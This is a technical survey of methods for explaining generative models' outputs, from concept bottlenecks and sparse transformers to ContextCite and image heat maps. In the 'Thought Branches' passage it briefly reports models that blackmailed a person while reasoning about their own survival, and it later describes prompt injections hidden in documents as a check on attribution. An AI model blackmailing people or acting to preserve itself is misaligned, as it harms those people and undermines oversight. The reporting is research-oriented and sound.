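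Bernold and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint reduces image quality. Their variant that produced better pictures used the full text encoder and predicted the noise instead of the finished image. But its reconstructions looked like noise, and a penguin's orange beak and feet came out bright blue. About 45% of the attribution went to padding, the blank tokens that fill out a short prompt.

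### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a network score a list of named concepts and compute its output from those scores. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. Training requires examples labelled with their concepts, and it penalises both wrong concept scores and wrong outputs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards anything the list leaves out. For a generator the loss would be severe, since concepts such as "red", "car" and "snow" don't determine where the pine trees in an image go.

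In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added an unnamed channel alongside the named concepts, with a penalty that discourages it from duplicating them. A user can see how strongly the "red" concept is active, turn it down and see how a generated car changes. According to *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), the team tested the design on several kinds of image generator, including diffusion models.

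In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) add the bottleneck to an already trained generator, so the method is post hoc with respect to the original training. But when the modified generator produces a picture through the bottleneck, the explanation of that picture is built in. If someone used the bottleneck to explain a picture from the original generator, the explanation would come after generation. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 25% over earlier work on standard datasets such as celebrity faces and birds, with training 4 to 15 times as fast.

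In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers and a text generator. They report that the classifiers match and sometimes beat ordinary ones, and that users can steer the generator through its concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* applied concept bottlenecks to models with up to 3 billion parameters that generate protein sequences.

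The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they made it. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them, and placed a concept module between the transformer and the output layer. The module splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

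h = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ is a weighted sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, û is the same for about three times as many unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the logit for a token (the raw score that softmax converts into a probability) splits the same way:

ℓ = k̂ᵀW + ûᵀW + εᵀW

where W holds the output weights for that token. For "1932", the explanation might list contributions from concepts such as "bridges" and "historical dates". That describes what kind of content the model was representing, but not whether the year came from document A.

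The split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, because ε is defined as h minus the other two parts. The three parts would therefore sum to h however badly the concepts fitted. Unless somebody edits a concept, the output layer receives the same h it would have received without the module. Training shapes h itself by penalising wrong concept scores and often dropping ε, so that the model has to predict from the concepts without it. After the main training stages, the concept module accounted for 87.6% of the size of the logit contributions on average. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction the named ones explain.

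In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs advertises that the model can trace any token to concepts, its context and training data. A reader objected in a post of the same title on the forum GreaterWrong that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

An experiment by Madsen and colleagues partly supports this worry. After pretraining a model on 1.2 trillion tokens, they added a concept's vector to its internal activations, generated text and had another language model rate how strongly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. The vectors had an effect, raising the average over 72 concepts from 0.03 to 1.07, but about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to such additions, and the average rose to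 1.25, so the ability to steer a concept depended partly on this extra training.

The other two kinds of tracing instead happen after generation. Steerling-8B scores the words of the prompt using integrated gradients, starting from a mask token that means "no information here". Training used this token constantly, which makes it a better starting point than a blank vector. However, the calculation also passes through blends of the mask and the real word, which did not occur in training. A search retrieves the training examples by similarity, but Madsen and colleagues say that similarity does not show influence.

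### Language models with very sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually keep fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it less likely that a concept is spread over many neurons.

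Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. At the same overall prediction quality, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary one. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

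The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type, taken from the second neuron, to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this explanation that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did similarly capable ordinary models. Because the error had not been used to construct the explanation, predicting it correctly is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a good fit to known cases.

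The explanation is built in, since the circuit consists of the model's own connections, but researchers still had to interpret it. Each of the three circuits interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated part of this work. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short program describing where the removal mattered, and tested the description on new text. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied undid most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid little.

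| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Between them, sparsity helps by a factor of about six. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no short description that reliably passes.

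### Rudin's argument for built-in explanations

Rudin (2019) wrote *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with predictions such as the risk of reoffending in mind.

1. A post hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely, because then it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases.
2. Even a correct one may omit too much to be useful. A heat map can show where a classifier looked without showing what it did with that region.
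3. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
4. Interpretable models need not be less accurate. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be interpretable.
5. People should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

The claim that post hoc explanations must be wrong holds for a surrogate meant to imitate the whole model, but not for narrower claims. If editing document A lowers the probability of "1932", that drop is a fact about the chatbot, even if it reveals little else. Madsen and colleagues object more carefully. They accept that post hoc methods can succeed, but argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a method measures what its users think it does.

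Built-in explanations also leave things out. The B-cos relevance scores don't show what a word did to the picture, and many of Steerling-8B's concepts have no names. Built-in explanations aren't always faithful, either. The B-cos contributions are exact only where no biases interfere. Concept models can have leakage, in which a concept's score carries information not covered by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. A person who reads that label would draw the wrong conclusion even though the arithmetic is right.

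An important question for generators is whether making a model interpretable must reduce its performance. Speith reports that this is a common view and that Rudin disputes it. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they have not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results for B-cos diffusion at 64 by 64 pixels do not show whether its loss of quality would persist in a large model.

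Madsen and colleagues argue that the harm a concept module does to performance doesn't grow with scale. They trained two families of language models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found what they call a small, fixed offset. Their curves only weakly support such a precise claim. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters of the smallest models but 4% of Steerling-8B, and this shrinking share alone makes the models with the module seem to catch up. For left-to-right models, the fitted limit on prediction error falls from 1.86 without the module to 1.19 with it (90% interval about 0.5 to 1.6). Taken literally, this would mean that the module makes very large models better at predicting text.

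The benchmark results are also hard to interpret. The base version of Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven tests, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, all of which used more computing power. After fine-tuning on instructions, it averages 33.6 on six tests, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA 8B, another diffusion language model. Differences in data and computing power could account for much of these gaps. To isolate the effect of the concept module, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model without it.

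In one of their smaller trials, Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder ε, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Performance dropped enough that they put it back. The size of the drop seems to depend on how much the constraint rules out. A concept module with a remainder may lose little performance at scale, but this is partly because the remainder lets through whatever the concepts miss.

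Rudin's conclusion doesn't apply to general-purpose generators, because nobody has built an interpretable one that performs as well as the best opaque ones. It is more convincing when a high-stakes task doesn't need a generator. For example, if an archive wants the year each of its bridges opened, and every history page has a field for the year, a short program can copy the field and show where it came from.

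## Target of the explanation

Whatever its timing, an explanation of the bridge answer may concern the year, the whole sentence or how the chatbot usually treats documents. A researcher who shows that the chatbot usually copies years from documents hasn't shown that it copied the year in this answer.

| Target | Text example | Picture example | Schneider's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of an output | Why 1932? | Why is the car red? | Local, focused |
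| A whole output | Why this sentence? | Why this picture? | Local, holistic |
| General behaviour | Does the chatbot usually follow documents? | Why do most of the cars face left? | Global |
| A whole conversation | Why did ten messages end in the wrong booking? | Why did five requests never produce a usable picture? | Entire interaction |

In the last column, Schneider's term "focused" means explaining one attribute of an output, and "holistic" means explaining all of them. A question can involve a conversation without having the conversation as its target. For example, if a user asks for a bigger car and the road changes too, "Why did the road change?" is about one feature of the second picture, though the earlier messages may help explain the change.

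*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines a local explanation as a simple function that imitates the model for inputs close to the actual prompt. This definition fits LIME but not chain-of-thought, which the paper also counts as local. The paper treats "global" as a synonym for "mechanistic", which merges the target of an explanation with its source, the place where researchers look for reasons. But researchers can trace the mechanism behind a single output, and they can measure a chatbot's general behavior, such as how often it follows documents, without looking inside it. *Explainable Generative AI* similarly lists the influence of training data, which is a source, among the things to explain, alongside tokens, image regions and objects.

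### Turning an output into a number

Most attribution methods need a number that can rise or fall when something changes. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that turns text into such a number a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, they keep the original answer y fixed and compute its average log-probability under an edited prompt x:

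S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where ℓ is the number of tokens. Suppose "The bridge opened in 1932." has six tokens, and deleting document A lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.09 without affecting the others. The average falls by 2.30 / 6, or 0.38. Because the average covers every token, it suits the whole sentence as a target, while a question about the year requires the log-probability of that token alone. In a 60-token answer, the same change to the year would lower the average by only 0.04.

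If a researcher can see only the chatbot's text, they can run the chatbot on the edited prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the old one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several similarity measures, including BERTScore, which compares texts using vectors that represent their words. Such a similarity score may barely change when "1932" becomes "1931", because the rest of the sentence is the same.

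In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on summaries and question answering, the log-probability ranked parts of the input noticeably differently from the similarity measures. It also held up best when they changed the number used for testing. BERTScore came closest to the log-probability on news summaries. They then asked 88 machine-learning practitioners to compare explanations, and significantly more of them judged the BERTScore versions to be better accounts of how the model wrote the summary. The researchers infer that having access only to the text may sometimes lose nothing. But the participants couldn't see what the model had used, so their judgements measure plausibility, and the paper cautions that the study concerns perception.

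Some targets fall between a token and a whole answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) lets the user pick which sentences of a response to explain. It trains a second model on observed prompts and responses to score how well their sentences go together. This can find prompt sentences that usually accompany such a response, but it doesn't test what happens when they are removed.

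*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also lists the answer's correctness as a possible target. Explaining why an answer is correct or incorrect is different from explaining why the model gave that answer. If 1932 is wrong and an edit to document A changes the answer to 1931, which is also wrong, the correctness score stays at zero even though the edit changed the answer.

Diffusion models provide no token probabilities, so researchers have to build a number from the picture:

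- For a region, they can compare the pixels inside a box around the car before and after deleting a word. The difference will be large if the car moves slightly, even if it is otherwise the same car.
- For an object, they can run a detector and record its score for "car" or "pine tree".
- For a broader resemblance, they can use a network such as CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as comparable vectors, and measure how close the picture is to "a red car".

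An explanation that uses a detector or similarity score depends on a second model as well as the generator. For example, deleting "snowy" from the prompt might darken the road and lower the detector's score for a car that hasn't changed.

Explanations of general behaviour usually give a rate or an average. For example, a researcher could change the year in 1,000 documents and find that the chatbot's answer changes to match in 700 of them. The 70% describes how the chatbot behaves overall, though individual cases differ.

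### Contrastive explanations

The question "Why 1932?" usually implies an alternative, such as "rather than 1923" or "rather than the spring". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) include this alternative, which they call the foil, in the calculation. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already built contrastive explanations for text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*.

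Yin and Neubig's main example is GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard method gives the most weight to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" could follow "from" just as well. The contrastive method highlights "dog" when it compares "barking" with the foil "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

One version of their method erases part of the input and compares the effects on the two tokens:

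contrast = [q(actual) − q′(actual)] − [q(foil) − q′(foil)]

Here q is the model's output for a token given the full input, and q′ is its output after the erasure. Suppose "1932" has probability 0.60 and "1923" has 0.30, and deleting a phrase from document A halves both.

| | With the phrase | Without it | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
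| "1923" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Contrast | | | 0.15 | 0 |

The phrase raises the combined probability of these years from 0.45 to 0.90 but doesn't affect which of them appears, because the odds between them stay at 2 to 1. The contrast is correctly zero in log-probabilities. It is also zero in logits, because converting them to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount. In raw probabilities the contrast is 0.15, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the phrase favours 1932. A contrastive explanation should therefore state which scale it uses.

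Yin and Neubig tested their methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified such words better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random scores. This result supports the faithfulness of contrastive scores only if the models choose "themselves" for the same reason a grammarian would.

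They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had made more likely.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient-based, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient-based, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions improved the guesses by about 1.5 percentage points. For erasure, the share of explanations that participants found useful rose by 18 points, so the explanations' persuasiveness increased much more than their helpfulness.

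The same calculation can also target GPT-2's general behaviour. For each of many common words, Yin and Neubig computed contrastive scores over 500 sentences and grouped foils with similar scores. For "he", one group consisted of female pronouns, and the input words that separated "he" from them included names and other gendered words. This explanation needs a separate entry from the explanation of a single prediction of "barking".

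For images, a researcher could subtract an image's similarity to "a blue car" from its similarity to "a red car". Words that only help a car appear should raise both scores, so their effects should largely cancel out.

### One output or the distribution behind it

Suppose the chatbot answered "1932" when the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.30, as above. Would it have given the same answer without the phrase?

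Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out how a chatbot would have answered an edited prompt, one should simply run it on that prompt, many times if necessary. The result is "1932" with probability 0.30, "1923" with 0.15 and something else with 0.55. On this view, the chatbot's original answer makes no difference.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the randomness fixed and changes only the input. It uses the Gumbel-max trick, a sampling method in which the program adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The program can save these numbers and reuse them with the edited prompt. If they weren't saved,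 *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer numbers that could have produced the observed text.

With the Gumbel numbers fixed, deleting the phrase can't turn "1932" into "1923". Both log-probabilities fall by 0.69, so whichever token had the higher total of log-probability and Gumbel number still has it. If all other tokens are treated as one, the answer stays "1932" half the time and otherwise becomes one of those other tokens. The output switches to another token only if that token has gained probability relative to the original one, a property called counterfactual stability.

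Other ways of sampling give a different result, even with the same probabilities. A program could draw one number between 0 and 1 and output "1932" below 0.60, "1923" from 0.60 to 0.90, and other tokens above that. After the deletion, the limits become 0.30 and 0.45. If the number drawn was 0.40, the answer changes from "1932" to "1923". The model's probabilities alone therefore don't determine what this answer would have been after the deletion.

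Beckers thinks stability is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) rewrites a student's text as it might have been with a different score, and for that purpose the new version should stay close to the original. But an explanation usually needs a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference, and stability makes such changes harder to find. His argument is strong for explanations of what a prompt tends to produce. But if the operator saved the random numbers and knows how the program used them, replaying the run answers a more specific question about the output the user received.

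The same choice arises with pictures, where a number called the seed determines the starting noise and any noise added later. A researcher can fix the seed, delete "snowy" from the prompt, and check whether the pine trees remain. Suppose they do, but in 100 new pictures per prompt, each with a different seed, trees appear in 60 with "snowy" and in 20 without it. Both results can be right, because the word makes trees three times as common overall even though this seed produces them either way. So "the trees are there because of *snowy*" is misleading about this picture, although it is true of the distribution.

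The number being explained has to suit the choice between a fixed seed and new seeds. With a fixed seed, a box around an object such as a car works as a target, provided the car stays roughly in place. With new seeds, the car may appear anywhere in the image, so the researcher needs a score for the car that doesn't depend on its position.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single sample is inadequate for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. To measure the effect of a sentence in the reasoning, they return to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning and compare the resulting answers with those that follow the original sentence:

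importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. In one scenario, models blackmailed a person and wrote sentences about their own survival while reasoning. Under a stricter version of the test, which also required that the idea never came back later, these sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Someone who read one transcript could easily have taken them for the motive.

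### Conversations and agent runs

In 2024, Schneider knew of no technique for explaining entire interactions, but suggested that models' explanations of themselves might work. Researchers have since published a lot on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as search engines or booking systems. Much of this work still explains a single statement or action and treats the rest of the conversation as the source.

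*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution method gives its highest score to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. The agent had decided earlier that the customer was eligible, based on a health reason the customer gave and an insurance record returned by a tool. Once the agent has restated such information, its later messages may draw on the restatement and hardly at all on the original.

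Tokengeist therefore works backwards. It scores all earlier messages, keeps up to three, and repeats the process for each one the agent wrote. From a tool's result, it goes to the message that called the tool. It stops at messages from the user or the operator, or after eight steps. With the two strongest scoring methods, the share of original sources it found rose on average from 18% to 87% on one set of airline and shop conversations.

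Other language models produced the reference answers, although people reviewed a sample. GPT-4.1 was the agent in these conversations, but smaller models supplied the attention weights, so the scores are more direct evidence of where the information was available than of what GPT-4.1 used. The improvement was similar when the smaller models traced conversations they had generated themselves. Tang and colleagues have not tested the method on ordinary conversations without tools.

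*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's record into observations and actions and attributes a chosen action to these components. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) objects to ranking the components to find a single "primary" one, and makes the auditor's question part of the task. An auditor might ask about different features of the same action, such as which policy allowed a refund or where its amount came from.

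*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) takes a whole message as the unit of explanation. The method averages the model's internal activations over the message and describes the average with a limited set of learned features. In one example, which the researchers picked by hand for its clear contrast, the message was a wrong answer to a puzzle about digits. Its features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while features computed token by token covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Using one set of features per message also keeps diagrams of how messages influence each other small enough to read.

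Failure attribution comes closer to explaining a whole run because its target is the outcome. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best of their three methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

One difficulty is deciding which step is responsible for a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) chooses the earliest step whose error causes the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) chooses the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Suppose one agent misreads 1932 as 1923 at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check the year, approves it at step 7. Step 3 is responsible under the first definition, but step 7 is responsible under the second because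 the run could still have succeeded until then. The second definition also depends on what counts as feasible, since a model that samples its words nearly always has some tiny chance of correcting itself.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the records of agent runs for specific faults, such as using the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. The model wasn't told which runs had failed. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. LIME and a related method could show which kinds of fault were associated with failure across many runs, but they couldn't reliably show what went wrong in a particular run. The language model's checks do identify faults in individual runs, but a fault in a failed run may not have caused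 the failure. Testing that would require correcting the fault and continuing the run from there, preferably several times.

Schneider's idea of explaining an interaction also included the user's behavior, such as why a person abandoned a task. For example, an illustrator may give up after five requests even though no single step went wrong, and the record of prompts and pictures may not contain the reason.

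## The prompt and supplied documents as source

An explanation's target is what a person asks about, and its source is where the explainer looks for reasons. Explanations with the same target can have different sources. If the year 1932 appears in an output, one explanation might point to document A, another to a page in the training data, and another to an attention head that copies dates. All three can be true at once, since training produced the head and the head copied the year from the document.

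Under this test, the source of a heat map made from attention weights is the prompt, because the map divides credit among the prompt's words, even though making it requires access to the model's interior. Documents that a search program inserts count as supplied even if the user never sees them. So do an operator's hidden instructions and the earlier messages in a conversation, including those the chatbot wrote. If a prompt enhancer rewrote "a red car on a snowy road" before the generator received it, crediting a word in the rewritten version doesn't yet show the user which of their own words mattered.

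### Removing documents and words

The most direct method is to delete one part of the input and measure the change. This is leave-one-out attribution:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

Here R is the response, Q the question, C the supplied text and sᵢ one part of it, such as a document or a sentence. Some methods replace the log-probability with the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit.

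Suppose a researcher runs the chatbot with every combination of the two documents and records the log-odds of "1932" after "The bridge opened in".

| Documents supplied | Log-odds of "1932" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| A only | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| B only | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Neither | −1.2 | 0.23 |

Removing A lowers the log-odds by 4.0 and removing B lowers them by 0.2, whether or not the other document is there. The log-odds are −1.2 with neither document, so with both they are −1.2 + 4.0 + 0.2 = 3.0. The chatbot therefore produces "1932" mainly because of the history page, and the visitor guide hardly matters. With neither document, it would still produce "1932" about a quarter of the time, presumably because of its training.

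Deleting part of a text can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage about John in Boston and Charlie in New York, followed by a sentence about what "he" sometimes does. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Leave-one-out is also slow because it needs a separate model run for each part. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes several ways to reduce the computation. One is to substitute a smaller model, but the smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores match the original model's.

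Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, found in pilot runs that even minor changes to an image prompt produced significantly different pictures. Deleting "red" from a prompt and comparing the pixels of the two pictures therefore can't isolate the word's effect on colour.

### When documents repeat each other

Now suppose the visitor guide also gives the opening year. The log-odds are 3.0 with both documents, 2.9 with either one alone, and −1.2 with neither. Removing just one document lowers the log-odds by only 0.1. Someone who looked only at these leave-one-out scores would conclude that the documents barely affected the answer, although together they raise the log-odds by 4.2.

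Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here d is the number of parts, f is the log-odds, and S runs over all sets of parts that leave out i. If A comes first, it raises the log-odds from −1.2 to 2.9, a gain of 4.1. If it comes second, it adds 0.1. The average is 2.1, and B has the same average, so the two values sum to 4.2, the total gain from adding both parts.

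Both 0.1 and 2.1 are correct. Someone deciding whether to remove document A needs the 0.1, which shows that the answer would barely change, while someone dividing credit for the answer needs the Shapley value of 2.1. But a reader who sees "2.1" beside document A may well assume that the answer depended on it.

The exact calculation requires a run for every combination of parts, or 2ᵈ runs for d parts. For 98 sentences, that is more than 10²⁹ runs. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear model to the sampled results and gives most weight to runs that keep nearly all or almost none of the parts. Palikhe and colleagues list one method of this family, TextGenSHAP, for answers drawn from retrieved documents. They also note that users of Shapley values still have to decide how to remove a part, so the problem with "he" remains.

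### ContextCite

ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates the effects of many sentences from a few dozen runs. It works as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into parts, usually sentences, and pick a statement in the response to explain.
2. Make random versions of the text, keeping each sentence with probability one half. Record each version as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
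3. For each version, compute the probability that the model would produce the original statement, given the question and the response up to that point. Convert this to log-odds, g(v).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list, and use its weights w as the scores.

The fit minimises

Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where b is a constant. The second term penalises nonzero weights, so most sentences end up with a weight of exactly zero. This technique, called the lasso, suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed then grows with the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

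In the first bridge example, the fitted weights are 4.0 for A and 0.2 for B, apart from slight shrinkage due to the penalty. In the example with the repeated year, a fit to all four combinations gives each document 2.1, the same as its Shapley value. However, the linear model predicts 4.0 with both documents, 1.9 with one and −0.2 with neither. Each prediction is off by 1.0 because a linear model can't represent the fact that either document is enough on its own.

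Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that repeated information would cause problems, and the problem grows with the number of copies. If five sentences each give the year and any one is enough, only one random version in 32 leaves out all five. Removing a given sentence therefore matters only when the other four are also missing. If removing all five has an effect of 4.2, each sentence gets a weight of about 0.26, while its Shapley value is 0.84. They recommend holding out a few random versions and checking whether the linear model predicts them, which would expose the problem.

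ContextCite was tested on news summaries and two sets of questions, with up to 1,000 examples from each. One test removes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls. The other removes random sentences and checks whether the scores correctly rank the resulting probabilities. With 32 runs, ContextCite generally matched or beat methods that used attention, gradients or the similarity between each sentence and the statement. Leave-one-out is by definition the best at finding the single most important sentence, but it needs a separate run for each sentence, and the encyclopedia articles in one question set averaged 166 sentences. ContextCite also picked out more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially when both had few runs.

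These tests measure faithfulness only in a narrow sense, since they check predictions about deletions with more deletions. Prompt injections offer a more independent check. These attacks hide an instruction in a document to take control of the response, so the researcher knows the cause in advance. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the top score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on the language model Llama-3-8B. In two sets of about 20 attacks on another model, Phi-3-mini, the rates were 90% and 85%. In one miss, the model refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model also refused when the injected text was removed, so ContextCite was probably right.

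The method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the response. It also misses indirect influence, which Tokengeist traces step by step. For example, if the chatbot adds that the bridge is 94 years old, document A may score close to zero for the age, because every run keeps the year already stated in the answer.

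### Gradients and attention weights

Gradients replace deletion with a very small change. A simple version adds up the size of the gradient of log p(R) with respect to the vector of each token in a sentence. This needs only one backward pass through the network, but it describes the response to tiny changes, and a model that barely reacts to a tiny change may react strongly to a deletion. Integrated gradients follows a path from a blank input x′ to the real input x:

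IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the number being explained, and the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). If the blank input behaves like a prompt without documents, and the model treats the two mentions of the year alike, each document again gets 2.1. The scores depend on the choice of blank input.

Attention weights require even less extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest score for a sentence is the total attention from the statement's tokens to that sentence, averaged over all heads and layers. Attention rollout is meant to trace information through the network. It averages each layer's attention matrices over heads, mixes the result in equal parts with the identity matrix to account for the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and then multiplies the matrices of successive layers.

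In the ContextCite tests, a simple average of attention scores came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. A user who had tested the average only on Llama-3-8B would have had no reason to expect the poor results on Phi-3-mini.

### Heat maps for the words of an image prompt

DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) is the method that Tang and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion. It collects the cross-attention weights for one word, enlarges each grid of weights to the size of the picture and adds them up:

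D_word[x, y] = Σ F_word[x, y], summed over all layers, heads and denoising steps

The result is a heat map for the word. To get a sharp outline, DAAM keeps only the pixels whose values are at least a set fraction of the map's maximum, such as 40%.

Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on 200 generated pictures, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped. They traced each object by hand and measured overlap as the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. For common objects, DAAM averaged about 65% on the ordinary captions and 61% on the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture would score about 20%, while the best programs trained to outline objects scored 80% to 84%. Human raters judged the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives to be close to "good", and those for numbers and adverbs closer to "fair".

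Tang and colleagues conclude that they have proved DAAM correct, but these tests measure where a map falls and how plausible it looks. A map for "car" could cover the car because the word caused the model to draw it, or because the word matched a shape the model was already drawing. In a third experiment, which comes closer to testing causes, they held the layout fixed and changed only the colour in a prompt about a car driving down the streets. The background changed colour along with the car, and the map for the colour word also spread well beyond the car. So if the snow beside the red car has a pink tint, the word "red" is a plausible cause.

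Adding up all the heads may blur the map. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) used only the 30 of 128 heads that responded most to animals. On 100 pictures of animals, the overlap rose slightly, from 75.4% to 77.7%. Their example of an ambiguous word is more useful. Given a prompt for a mouse among office objects, the generator drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map from the "animals" heads covered only the animal, and the map from the "electronics" heads covered only the device.

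In newer image generators that use joint attention, attention to the word "red" may partly be attention to what the model has already generated, because *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text vectors carry information about the picture.

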